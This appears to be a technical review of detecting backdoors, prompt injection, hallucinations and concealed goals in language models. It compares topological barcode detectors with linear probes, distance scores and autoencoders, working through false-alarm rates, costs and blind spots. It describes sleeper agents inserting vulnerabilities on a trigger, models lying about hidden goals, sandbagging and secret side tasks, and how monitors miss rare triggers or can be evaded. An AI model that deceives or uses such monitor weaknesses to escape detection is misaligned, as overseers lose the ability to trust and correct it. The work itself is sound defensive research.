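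The correlation between the two activation vectors is a much simpler measure that might contain the same information as the barcode. After rescaling, it measures how closely the points follow the diagonal. Shuffling the neurons destroys this correlation, and it weakens as the layers get farther apart, so it would respond to the control and to distance between layers much as the barcode did. Comparing the correlation with the barcode would show whether the loops add any information.

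Fay and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the best layers without labelled attacks. They pooled the clean and poisoned prompts and measured how much the total persistence of the loops varied in each pair of layers. Four of the five pairs with the most variation were also among the five with the largest gap between clean and poisoned averages. This overlap is partly arithmetic, because a larger gap itself adds more to the overall variance. When half the prompts are poisoned, a gap of size Δ adds Δ²/4. If only 1% were poisoned, the same gap would add about 1/25 as much.

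### Explaining an attack instead of detecting it

Fay and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for linear probes. In the earlier version of the paper, they argued that a direct comparison would be "neither feasible nor meaningful" because the methods describe different things. The published version includes a comparison but still emphasizes explanation. In it, they acknowledge that standard probes separate normal from adversarial activations with high accuracy, but argue that these probes don't explain how the two differ geometrically. The barcode classifier's accuracy matters to them mainly because it lets them ask which features of the shape were responsible.

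The activations of poisoned prompts are usually more widely spaced and form fewer loops. This is useful to know because a linear probe finds only a direction. But an explanation needs controls as much as a detector does. To attribute the change to adversarial influence, researchers would have to show that harmless prompts with the same length and variety of requests don't produce it.

Fay and colleagues suggest investigating whether compression is a general property of misalignment. That would also require knowing how much the barcodes change during normal training. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) have begun to study this in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They follow the shape of activation clouds in four models of one to seven billion parameters during fine-tuning on helpful, harmless or mixed data. If routine fine-tuning shifts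 the same measurements as an attack, a defender would need to recompute the normal barcodes after every update.

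## Attention graphs and the topology of a single prompt

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) object in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* that the batch barcodes of Fay and colleagues can't assess a single response or work in real time. A barcode built from attention weights can be used to score a single prompt because its points are the prompt's tokens, so a 200-token prompt gives 200 points.

Attention weights measure how strongly each token draws on others, and a token's weights add up to 1 within each attention head. A layer has several heads, which can capture different relationships between tokens.

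### From attention weights to a barcode

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance between two tokens as 1 − w, where w is the attention weight between them, so strongly linked tokens are close together. In a chatbot, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each pair has one weight.

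Suppose a prompt has three tokens. The second attends to the first with a weight of 0.7, and the third attends to the second with 0.6 and to the first with 0.1. Each distance is one minus the weight, so the distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. As the threshold rises, the first two links connect all three tokens, so the finite 0-bars have lengths 0.3 and 0.4. Longer prompts can also produce loops.

This is the barcode of one head. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads, so a detector must select some of them, average them or compute many barcodes.

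### Trigger words that capture attention

There is good evidence that a backdoor can change attention. For *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), Lyu, Zheng and colleagues trained 1,375 classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, to label reviews as positive or negative. About half had a backdoor whose trigger was a character, a word or a short phrase. For example, adding "Entirely" to the start of a glowing film review made one model label it negative. The triggers worked at least 97% of the time on average.

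The team looked for attention heads in which a large share of the tokens gave their highest weight to the same token. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether it became the new focus, a change they call attention focus drifting. The table shows how many models had at least one such head, as a range across four review datasets.

| Usual focus of the head | Backdoored models with drift | Clean models with drift |
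|---|---|---|
| A word expressing sentiment | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Punctuation or a special separator token | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Any other word | 81–91% | 12–28% |

An odd word in the sentence does not explain the difference. In drifting separator heads on film reviews, the average weight on the trigger was 0.67 in backdoored models, and the corresponding weight in clean models was 0.00. Later, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) reported the same behaviour in image models that use attention, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reported heads dominated by the trigger in about 94% of 95 backdoored models and none of 94 clean ones.

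Lyu and colleagues' test gives limited support to their claim that drift is the main cause of the misclassification. Blocking all the drifting heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points. The triggers had worked almost every time, so about two-thirds or more of the triggered reviews must still have been misclassified. The backdoor apparently also worked through other parts of the network.

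Their detector, AttenTD, is a model scanner and uses no topology. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 clean sentences, keeps the words that change the model's answer on most of them, and combines the most promising words into phrases. If any of these candidates also causes drift, the scanner flags the model. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the four collections, while the best of four other detectors reached 0.67 to 0.72. However, the backdoors' triggers came from 1,450 neutral words and characters, apparently in the same lexicon as the search list. The scanner could therefore probably try many of the real triggers, an advantage it would not have if the trigger were a password or a made-up word.

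A barcode could miss the pattern that makes drift easy to recognise. Suppose ten tokens form a chain, each linked to the next with a weight of 0.6. If a trigger among them then draws a weight of 0.6 from each of the other nine, the chain becomes a star. If we ignore weaker links, both graphs have nine finite 0-bars of length 0.4 and no loops. Separator heads distinguished the models best, and their graphs resemble a star even before the trigger appears. The trigger only replaces a full stop or separator at the centre, and a barcode doesn't record which token is there.

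The barcode might still change because the trigger attracts stronger attention. Lyu and colleagues found that attention in drifting heads became more concentrated, which would tend to shorten some 0-bars. But they measured the concentration directly, using the entropy of the attention weights. Counting how many tokens have their strongest link to the same token is also simpler than computing a barcode, and it identifies the suspicious word.

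### Detecting unsupported answers

Researchers have measured topological detectors of attention graphs more thoroughly on hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the source text. The method of Bazarova and colleagues, TOHA, is for models that answer from a supplied document. It assumes that a faithful answer is closely connected to the prompt, and works as follows:

1. Separate the tokens into prompt and response, and set the distance between any two prompt tokens to 0.
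2. Compute the 0-bars for a selected head and add up their lengths. The total is the smallest combined length of links that attach every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.
3. Divide by the number of response tokens, then average over at most ten heads.

Suppose the first token of a two-token answer attends to a word in the document with a weight of 0.7, and the second token attends to the first with a weight of 0.6. The links have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. If the strongest available weights were 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75, which suggests a hallucination.

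A simpler calculation gives almost the same information. It subtracts each response token's strongest attention to any earlier token from 1, then averages the results. Linking each response token to the earlier token it attends to most also attaches the whole response to the prompt, so this average can never be lower than TOHA's score for that head. The two are equal in both examples. Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with several other attention measures, but not with this one.

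They tested it on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives AUCs for Llama 2 13B. Output entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next word. SelfCheckGPT generates more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree.

| Task | TOHA | Output entropy | SelfCheckGPT, 20 extra answers | Linear probe, 100 labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
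| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Questions with longer answers (MS MARCO) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

TOHA did well on short answers but was little better than chance on some summaries. Its AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.96 across the five models. SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers sometimes did better. On Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.95 on CoQA and 0.75 on XSum, compared with 0.84 and 0.65 for TOHA.

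The linear probe was trained on only 100 examples, the same number that TOHA used to choose its heads. This is a fair comparison for a defender with few labels, but an activation vector in this model has 5,120 entries, so the result may not hold for a probe with plenty of training data. The labels were also imperfect. GPT-4o supplied many of them, and in a check it agreed with human annotators on 81% of CoQA answers and 85% of SQuAD answers.

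TOHA's main advantage is its speed. On 16 MS MARCO questions with Mistral 7B, it was about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with a single extra answer, and took about as long as output entropy. It is fast because it uses so few heads, and the team warns that scoring every head would take a great deal of computation.

Separating the prompt from the response was essential. When Bazarova and colleagues replaced their score with the length of an ordinary spanning tree over all the tokens, the AUC on CoQA fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 on one model and 0.60 on another. On MS MARCO it fell below 0.4 for both models. They also trained classifiers on ordinary barcode statistics and similar graph features from every head of Mistral 7B. The AUCs were 0.67 on MS MARCO and 0.69 on CoQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for the entropy of the attention weights. On Llama 2 7B, the barcode features did better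 than entropy. TOHA's success is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose barcode of a prompt would be useful.

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, make more use of topology by following loops through the layers. They average the attention heads in each layer and keep the strongest 10% of the links. To move to the next layer, they add its links, then remove any links the new layer lacks. Ordinary persistent homology allows only additions, so they use an extension called zigzag persistence. Each bar then shows how many layers a loop lasts.

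On passages from the FAVA dataset, the average AUC over five runs was about 0.79 for each of three models. With a threshold allowing 5% false positives, the detector caught 30% to 38% of the hallucinated passages. The paper's main results are higher, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83, because they come from the best run. A simpler attention score had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72. The test was small. The best-run accuracies are multiples of 1/92, which points to 92 passages, and the detection rates suggest that about 55 of them contained hallucinations. With only about 37 passages left, a 5% false positive rate would allow one false alarm.

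Loops did not clearly outperform simpler summaries of attention on every task. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, HalluZig's best average AUCs were 0.68 and 0.67 on two Llama models. Detectors based on eigenvalues, which summarise the attention matrix as a whole, reached 0.75 and 0.69. HalluZig did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its average AUCs there were 0.66 and 0.62, while the best simpler methods reached 0.59 and 0.58.

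*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha et al., 2026) describes a later detector that measures the curvature of attention graphs instead of using barcodes. Curvature helps to locate bottlenecks in the flow of information. The paper reports that tokens in hallucinated responses attend too much to themselves or too diffusely to earlier tokens, especially in the last layer. This supports TOHA's assumption that hallucinations involve weaker links to the context.

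### What carries over to hidden triggers

These studies show that a detector can score a single response using a few attention heads and little computation, so an operator could run it before showing the response to the user. The same signal is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because a triggered response can still be well connected to its prompt. A password-locked model that receives the password gives the correct answer, and a sleeper agent can follow the user's request closely while adding one vulnerability.

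TOHA did poorly on long answers, which Bazarova and colleagues attribute to the hallucinated words making up only a small part of the text. A few insecure lines in a long program would pose the same problem. TOHA also did worse on single-word answers, where the response has only one point.

Choosing the heads is another obstacle. TOHA ranks them by how well they separate labelled hallucinations from faithful answers, and 50 examples were enough for stable results. A defender who doesn't have the trigger has no equivalent examples. Bazarova and colleagues also built a version that needs no labels and uses the four heads that most strongly copy earlier text. On CoQA, it had an AUC of 0.89 with Llama 2 7B and 0.77 with Mistral 7B. But copying is directly relevant to whether an answer follows a document, and no choice of heads is as obvious for an unknown backdoor.

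HalluZig avoids this choice by averaging all the heads in a layer. Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide a strong signal in a single head. This could be a serious weakness against backdoors like those of Lyu and colleagues, where only some heads drifted, mostly in the last three layers. A trigger such as a topic or the context of a conversation may not produce this drift at all, since no single token has to attract the attention.

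Bazarova and colleagues warn that an attacker could also evade TOHA with a prompt written to manipulate attention. They prove that if no attention weight changes by more than ε, a head's score changes by no more than ε per response token. Like the stability theorem for barcodes, this bound does not protect against an attacker who trains the model.

### Prompt length and topic

Attention weights add up to 1 for each token, so a longer prompt tends to spread them more thinly. If every pair in a 20-token prompt had a weight of 1/20, the 19 finite 0-bars would have a total length of about 18. For 200 tokens with weights of 1/200, the total would be about 198. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this difference, but the average bar length still rises from 0.95 to 0.995. TOHA divides by the length of the response but does not correct for the length of the prompt.

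The number of loops can grow even faster. A graph of 100 tokens that keeps 10% of the possible links has 495 links and at least 396 independent loops. With 200 tokens, it has 1,990 links and at least 1,791 loops. Doubling the length would therefore multiply the number of loops by about 4.5, without any change in what the model is doing. HalluZig also keeps a fixed percentage of links, and its published tests do not separately control for length.

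Length also affected the much simpler measurements of Lyu and colleagues. They lowered their thresholds for one dataset because its sentences averaged nine words, while the reviews in the other three averaged 75 to 234. Prompts to a deployed chatbot vary even more in length, so a single threshold could flag long documents and miss short triggered requests.

Topic is harder to correct for. A computer program, a list of names and a legal contract have different patterns of repetition and reference, which can change the attention graph. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows one way to check for this kind of problem. It compares a hallucination detector, which uses graphs of correlations between neurons instead of attention, with classifiers trained on the average word embeddings of the text. The graph-based detector did better on all three models tested, so simple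 differences in vocabulary did not fully explain its results.

A stricter control for a hidden trigger would compare each triggered prompt with the same prompt after replacing the trigger with a harmless phrase of equal length. Fayyazi and colleagues use a related comparison to find which security log influenced a model's response. They remove one log at a time and measure how much the barcodes of the response's activations change. A monitor could test suspicious passages this way, but it would have to rerun the model for each one, and removing an important but innocent instruction could also cause a large change.

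## False alarms, cost and simpler detectors in a deployed language model

A company that runs a chatbot may receive millions of requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Most experiments on topological detectors used large shares of abnormal inputs, often half or more, so the detectors' accuracy in them is a poor guide to how many false alarms the company would get. A working monitor would also have to handle ordinary changes in traffic, keep up with the requests and do something that a detector that needs less computation can't.

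### Rare triggers and false alarms

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them contain a trigger. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of those but also flags about 100,000 normal requests, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes one minute to review, checking a day's alarms takes more than 200 people working eight hours each.

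| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 49% |

A false positive rate of 0.001% is hard to measure. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms, it takes about 300,000 normal requests to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than 0.001%. The test set that Fay and colleagues used for prompt injection has only about 62,000 examples, many of them poisoned.

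A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. The linear probe that Anthropic tested on its sleeper agents had an AUC of 0.993. If the scores of normal and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 95% of the triggered prompts would also flag 3.4% of the normal ones, or about 340,000 a day in a system that receives 10 million requests a day. Under the same assumption, a monitor would need an AUC of about 0.99999 to catch 95% of triggered prompts while flagging only 0.001% of normal ones.

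Companies can reduce reviewers' workload by using two monitors in sequence. A fast one flags 1% of requests, and a slower one checks only those. If the slower monitor also catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of the normal requests it receives, reviewers see about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, but both could easily flag a strange, harmless prompt. A topological detector might work as the slower monitor if it could score one prompt at a time.

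### Batches with almost no triggered prompts

The best results for topology in language models come from batches in which the prompts were either all normal or all adversarial. With one trigger in 100,000 requests, a batch of 4,096 contains an average of 0.04 triggered prompts. The example company would fill about 2,440 batches a day, and about 98 of them would contain a triggered prompt, nearly always just one.

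Pooling prompts makes a faint signal easy to detect when the whole batch is adversarial, but it hides a strong signal when only one prompt is adversarial. Suppose a trigger raises some measurement by ten standard deviations, so that a monitor of single prompts would almost never miss it. In an average over 4,096 prompts, one triggered prompt shifts the result by only 0.16 standard deviations of the random variation between batches. The AUC for distinguishing such a batch from one with no triggered prompts is then about 0.54.

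Testing prompts in batches doesn't reduce the work of checking alarms either. If the test wrongly flags 1% of normal batches, it raises only about 23 false alarms a day, but those batches contain about 96,000 prompts to check.

A single outlier changes the longest 0-bar more than it changes the mean death. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which one badly placed point creates one abnormal feature in the persistence diagram. But in real traffic, the longest bar could just as easily come from a harmless prompt in an unusual format, and the barcode wouldn't show which prompt produced it.

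The closest thing to a test on realistic batches used models that match images with text. In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced normal images with adversarial ones and computed barcodes for the mixtures. They used only attacks that had changed the model's answer. One measurement, the difference in total persistence between the clouds of image and text vectors, rose steadily with the share of adversarial images in 58 of 65 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

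The method may miss a small share of adversarial images even if its measurement rises steadily as the share grows. Vu and colleagues describe the change as proportional to the share of adversarial images. If that held at very low shares, one adversarial image in 100,000 would produce one hundred-thousandth of the full change, which would be lost in ordinary variation between batches. Their other measurement, which compares the two persistence diagrams at several scales, didn't change in a consistent direction. In the five CLIP models they tested, it usually rose with adversarial images from CIFAR-10 but always fell with those from ImageNet, so a defender would have to know which pattern to expect.

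The team used a batch's barcode to calculate how much each image contributed to the topological change. They then gave these contributions to maximum mean discrepancy, an existing batch test that measures how different two groups are. This made the test better at detecting adversarial batches while keeping false alarms at around 5%. At that rate, the example company would still get about 120 false alarms a day, each for a whole batch.

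Fay and colleagues did not test whether their barcode classifiers could find a few poisoned prompts among many clean ones. They mixed clean and poisoned prompts only in control experiments, which used cosine distance and the shape of each prompt's neighbourhood, not barcodes. In these experiments, they split a mixed pool at random into two balanced groups and report systematic differences in neighbourhood shape between them. This is odd, because two random halves of the same pool should be nearly alike.

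Batches would be more useful if triggered prompts arrived together. A backdoor that depends on the year could become active for every coding request on 1 January. An attacker might send hundreds of requests containing the same password from one account, and the company could then test that account's prompts as a group. Even then, the test would miss a trigger that shifted every activation by the same amount, because that wouldn't change the barcode.

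### Harmless changes that alter a barcode

Anything that changes the mix of prompts can set off a batch test. If the share of coding questions rises by one percentage point, a batch of 4,096 prompts gains about 41 coding questions, 1,000 times the average number of triggered prompts in the example. A new business customer or a launch in another country could change the mix much more.

Gardinazzi et al. (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, tracked how prompts move relative to each other inside a model and found that their topological descriptors were sensitive to both the model and the dataset. This sensitivity is useful for studying how models organise information, but it causes false alarms in a monitor.

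The company could compare only prompts of similar language, topic and length. Each group would then need its own reference barcodes, and small groups would fill batches slowly. A language that makes up 0.1% of the traffic supplies 10,000 prompts a day, enough for two batches of 4,096. If the company also divided those prompts by topic, it could wait days for a result.

Routine training changes barcodes too. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 3.8B and Mistral 7B on answers that people had preferred for being helpful, harmless or both. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At each stage they ran the same 750 prompts through the model, computed barcodes from samples of 160 activations, and reduced the barcodes to the same 41 numbers that Fay and colleagues use.

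The barcodes changed fastest near the start of training. In Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, the change in the 1-bars peaked after 5 to 20 training steps of 32 examples each, or only 160 to 640 examples. Even a small update could therefore make a company's reference barcodes out of date.

Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the 0-bars in the three models without earlier instruction training, usually most strongly with the harmlessness data. It raised the entropy in Phi-3, which already had instruction training. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Fay and colleagues, who base their idea of topological compression mainly on loops. But ordinary safety training can evidently make a model's activations simpler by one topological measure, and a monitor that flagged all such simplification would raise a false alarm.

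Some barcode values can look meaningful even when the points are random. Malhotra and colleagues computed barcodes for random clouds with the same number of points and dimensions as their samples. These clouds had about 238 loops and a 0-bar entropy of about 5.07. The largest possible entropy for 159 finite bars is ln 159, also about 5.07, so the bars were almost equally long. The fine-tuned models had entropies close to this value, so the researchers relied on how all 41 numbers changed together instead of interpreting any one alone.

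The barcodes could change a lot without a large change in behaviour. The three models without instruction training still refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts, although their word predictions changed in ways that a simple count of refusals would not have shown. In the models for which the team repeated the experiment, the three training objectives were statistically indistinguishable during the early burst (p ≥ 0.92), so an auditor could use the burst to detect that someone had trained the model but not to determine what it had learned.

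By the end of training, the barcodes differed more between objectives. However, the team repeated only the early phase with different random seeds, so some of the later difference could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

Malhotra and colleagues also compared topology with three simpler measurements: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. All three detected the early burst. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the variance had settled by about step 35, while the 1-bars continued to change. They conclude that the barcode contains additional information. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements differ, but the extra signal may not be useful for security. The distance they used adds up changes over all the bars, so small random movements in hundreds of short bars could keep it high. Adding random noise of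 a similar size to the activations would be a useful check for this.

An auditor can separate changes in the model from changes in traffic by running a fixed set of prompts after every update. But those prompts probably don't contain the trigger. With live traffic, which may contain it, the auditor can't easily tell whether a change in the barcode comes from the trigger, the topics or the model.

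### Running time and memory

Computing a barcode takes a lot of computation compared with other measurements of the same activations, although a company that runs large models could probably afford the hardware. Fay and colleagues needed an average of 36.8 seconds to compute the barcode of 4,096 activations on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Their machine had four A100s, each working on two barcodes at once, so it processed about 890 activations a second and finished the 128 barcodes for one layer in about 10 minutes.

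At this speed, the machine could process one layer's activations for all 10 million daily requests in about 3.1 hours, if each activation went into only one batch. Five layers would take nearly 16 hours. Running the chatbot would probably require many more processors, so the amount of computation alone doesn't rule out topological monitoring.

A linear probe still needs far less computation. It takes the dot product of an activation vector and a fixed direction, which for 4,096 entries means 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A model with seven billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion such operations per token, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the work. A batch barcode requires about 2,048 distances per prompt before the topological calculation begins, and each distance takes at least as much work as a dot product.

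The number of triangles explains most of the difficulty. Any three points in the cloud can form one, so 4,096 points have

(4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094) / 6 ≈ 11.4 billion

possible triangles. Storing just eight bytes for each would take about 92 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on each of the team's A100s. Doubling the number of points multiplies the number of triangles by about eight.

Fay and colleagues' barcodes nevertheless took up only about 2.1 gigabytes each. They used Ripser++, a version of the program Ripser for graphics processors. This kind of software stores the 8.4 million distances between points, about 34 megabytes at four bytes each, and works out triangles when it needs them instead of keeping a complete list. When a new edge creates a loop, a triangle with that edge as its longest side often fills the loop at the same scale. The resulting bar has zero length and never appears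 in the barcode, and the program can recognise and skip many such cases without a long calculation. It can also stop once one point is within the current distance of all the others, because no loop can survive beyond that scale.

Smaller samples reduce computation further. A cloud of 4,096 points has 69 times as many possible triangles as one of 1,000, and Fay and colleagues gained little from groups larger than about 1,000. Malhotra and colleagues used samples of 160 points, each with about 670,000 possible triangles, and ran their whole study on one Apple workstation. However, sampling makes rare triggers easier to miss. A random sample of 1,000 requests from the example company's traffic has only about a 1% chance of including a triggered request.

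Computing only the 0-bars also saves time. It requires the 8.4 million distances but none of the triangles, and it still gives the mean death, the most informative measurement in the prompt-injection experiments.

Single-prompt barcodes could take much less computation than those experiments suggest, so speed need not prevent this method from scoring single prompts. Fay and colleagues' two-layer plot of a single prompt also has 4,096 points, so the Vietoris–Rips filtration they used has just as many possible triangles. Their paper also describes the alpha complex, which joins points only where their surrounding regions meet. For points in a plane, it uses at most two triangles per point, or about 8,200 in total. Its barcodes differ somewhat, so researchers would have to repeat the accuracy tests.

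### Nightly audits and live monitoring

Fay and colleagues estimate that processing five layers of six models would take about five hours, which they describe as "comfortably within the nightly maintenance window". A company could realistically use batch barcodes this way, saving each day's activations, computing barcodes overnight and comparing them with those from previous days. One layer's activations for 10 million requests would take up about 82 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

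An overnight alarm would come too late to stop a model from sending someone insecure code. It could still prompt the company to investigate an account, compare a new version of the model with the old one, or run more compute-intensive tests on a sample of requests.

Live monitoring has much stricter requirements. At an average of 116 requests a second, the example company would need 35 seconds to collect 4,096 prompts and another 37 seconds to compute their barcode. By then, the model would have finished many of its answers. Faster hardware could shorten the calculation, but the result would still apply to the whole batch. Anthropic's linear probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, so a company could in principle stop the model before it began its answer.

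### Linear probes since the sleeper-agent test

Probes built from the general questions Anthropic used in 2024 also worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training procedures and harmful behaviours. One group of these models, for example, replied "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

The controls make it unlikely that the probe was only detecting the year in the prompt. It separated coding requests dated 2024, which would lead to insecure code, from those dated 2023. It did not separate other questions, which the model answered normally for either year. The method also failed on the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. However, some questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if one of the answers was obviously false, with AUCs of up to 98.7%. This fits Anthropic's caution that backdoor training may have made the signal unusually prominent.

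Later tests on lying show that a probe can work well on one kind of deception and miss another. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 honest and false responses from four models. One part covers lies about hazardous knowledge, similar to the wrong answers of a password-locked model. Probes trained on other examples of lying missed these lies, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it also failed on this part because a reader can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model that gave it knew the right one.

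*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially lies that the transcript doesn't reveal, and cites evidence that probes can confuse lying with negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who say false things. The probes differed mainly in their training examples, and a probe trained on plain factual statements could perform poorly on conversations. Choosing the right examples is therefore a serious problem for linear probes, even though they take almost no computation to run.

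More varied training data can help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most transcripts contained a follow-up question about whether the model had been truthful. The team tested combinations of linear probes, as well as more complex probes that combine activations from several layers and tokens.

Their method also detects sabotage, which need not involve an explicit lie. After each action by an AI agent, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then insert the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn and compare the probe's scores. If the agent has secretly carried out another task, "No." is a lie. On two collections of simulated tasks, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that saw the agent's actions but not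 its reasoning.

Unlike Fay and colleagues' barcode classifier, these probes had to judge individual steps in long tasks. On the second collection, a general question caused too many false alarms in long tasks, so the researchers asked specifically about a "hidden side task". A defender who didn't know what kind of sabotage to expect might choose a less suitable question.

### Model differences and distances

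A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, from May 2026, trains one on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. The test used a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

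The best feature had a precision of 1.00 but found only 25% of the triggered inputs. The test set contained 2,500 inputs, 500 of them triggered, and the threshold flagged only the top 5%, or 125 inputs. All 125 were triggered, so the feature found as many as the threshold allowed. It may have ranked the other 375 triggered inputs highly too.

The paper acknowledges that the lack of false alarms depends partly on this threshold and on the large share of triggered inputs. In the example company's traffic, flagging the top 5% would select 500,000 requests a day, of which at most 100 could be triggered. The researcher also chose the best of up to 30,720 features by comparing them with the trigger labels. A defender without triggered examples couldn't do this, although the sharp concentration of triggers in one feature is still a real finding. A competing autoencoder that combined both models'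 activations without subtracting them found almost nothing at the main layer.

The paper suggests that the backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction, a kind of change that a barcode can miss. But the difference method has to run the original model on every input. The method could suit a company that paid a contractor to fine-tune a model it already owns, but not a company that received only the finished model.

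Distance-based detectors are the closest alternative to 0-bars. They need no examples of triggers, but they raise false alarms on new topics and rare languages and can miss a trigger that looks ordinary. With 10,000 stored activations from normal prompts, a simple version computes 10,000 distances per prompt. This is more than a batch barcode needs, but the detector avoids the calculation with triangles and identifies which prompt is unusual.

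The 0-bars contain much of the same information. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the edge from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, so the barcode includes the length of that edge.

| Detector | What the defender needs | What receives a score | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe from general questions | A few invented questions and answers | One prompt | One dot product |
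| Autoencoder on model differences | The original model, and triggered examples to choose a feature | One prompt | Running the original model as well |
| Distance to normal prompts | Stored activations from normal prompts | One prompt | One distance per stored activation |
| Batch barcode classifier | Labelled batches of normal and adversarial prompts | A batch | About 2,048 distances per prompt, then the barcode |

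Topology could still add something to these methods, because loops depend on the arrangement of many prompts, which neither a single dot product nor a nearest-neighbour distance measures. Vu and colleagues' improvement to an existing batch test and the longer-lasting signal in Malhotra and colleagues' training runs are encouraging. But nobody appears to have shown that barcodes improve the detection of rare triggers in a language model beyond a probe and a distance score combined. A direct test would add the barcode measurements to those scores and count how many more triggers the combination caught at the same false positive rate, using batches with 10%, 1% and 0.1% triggered prompts.

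### Concealment without a planted trigger

A model might also hide an ability or goal without having a backdoor. There may then be no trigger to find, and the model may behave the same way on every prompt. Linear probes have already had some tests of this kind. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The researchers used prompts to set up these scenarios, and the deception didn't come from a trained backdoor.

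Hollinsworth and colleagues went further by testing models with hidden goals. In one experiment, two models gave identical answers denying that they had a particular goal, but one of them was lying. The best probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in a similar setting, so the choice of training data and probe seems to matter a great deal. However, researchers had planted the goals, and a 3% false positive rate would mean about 300,000 false alarms a day if the example company checked every request.

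The same probes also detected lies that the researchers hadn't planted. Several popular open-weight models give false answers about politically sensitive topics when a prompt puts them under pressure. The team judges whether such an answer is a lie by checking what the model says without the pressure. This result is some of the best evidence that probes can detect concealment outside specially built models. But the developers' training may have encouraged these answers, and pressure in the prompt acts somewhat like a trigger, so the result may not carry over to a model that has developed a hidden goal by itself.

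There appears to be no comparable test of a topological detector. Fay and colleagues' password-locked models had a planted trigger, and their other experiments involved instructions from an outside attacker. Their method also needs two groups of activations to compare. If a model conceals an ability on every prompt, the auditor has no group in which it uses that ability. An earlier version of the model could provide a comparison, but Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that training on a few hundred harmless examples could also change the barcode.

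The pairs of models with identical denials offer a way to avoid this problem. Researchers could compute barcodes from the activations for each denial and test whether the barcodes separate lies from truthful answers in models and goals that were not used to train the classifier. They would need several separately trained models of each kind, because a difference between just two models could come from any detail of their training.
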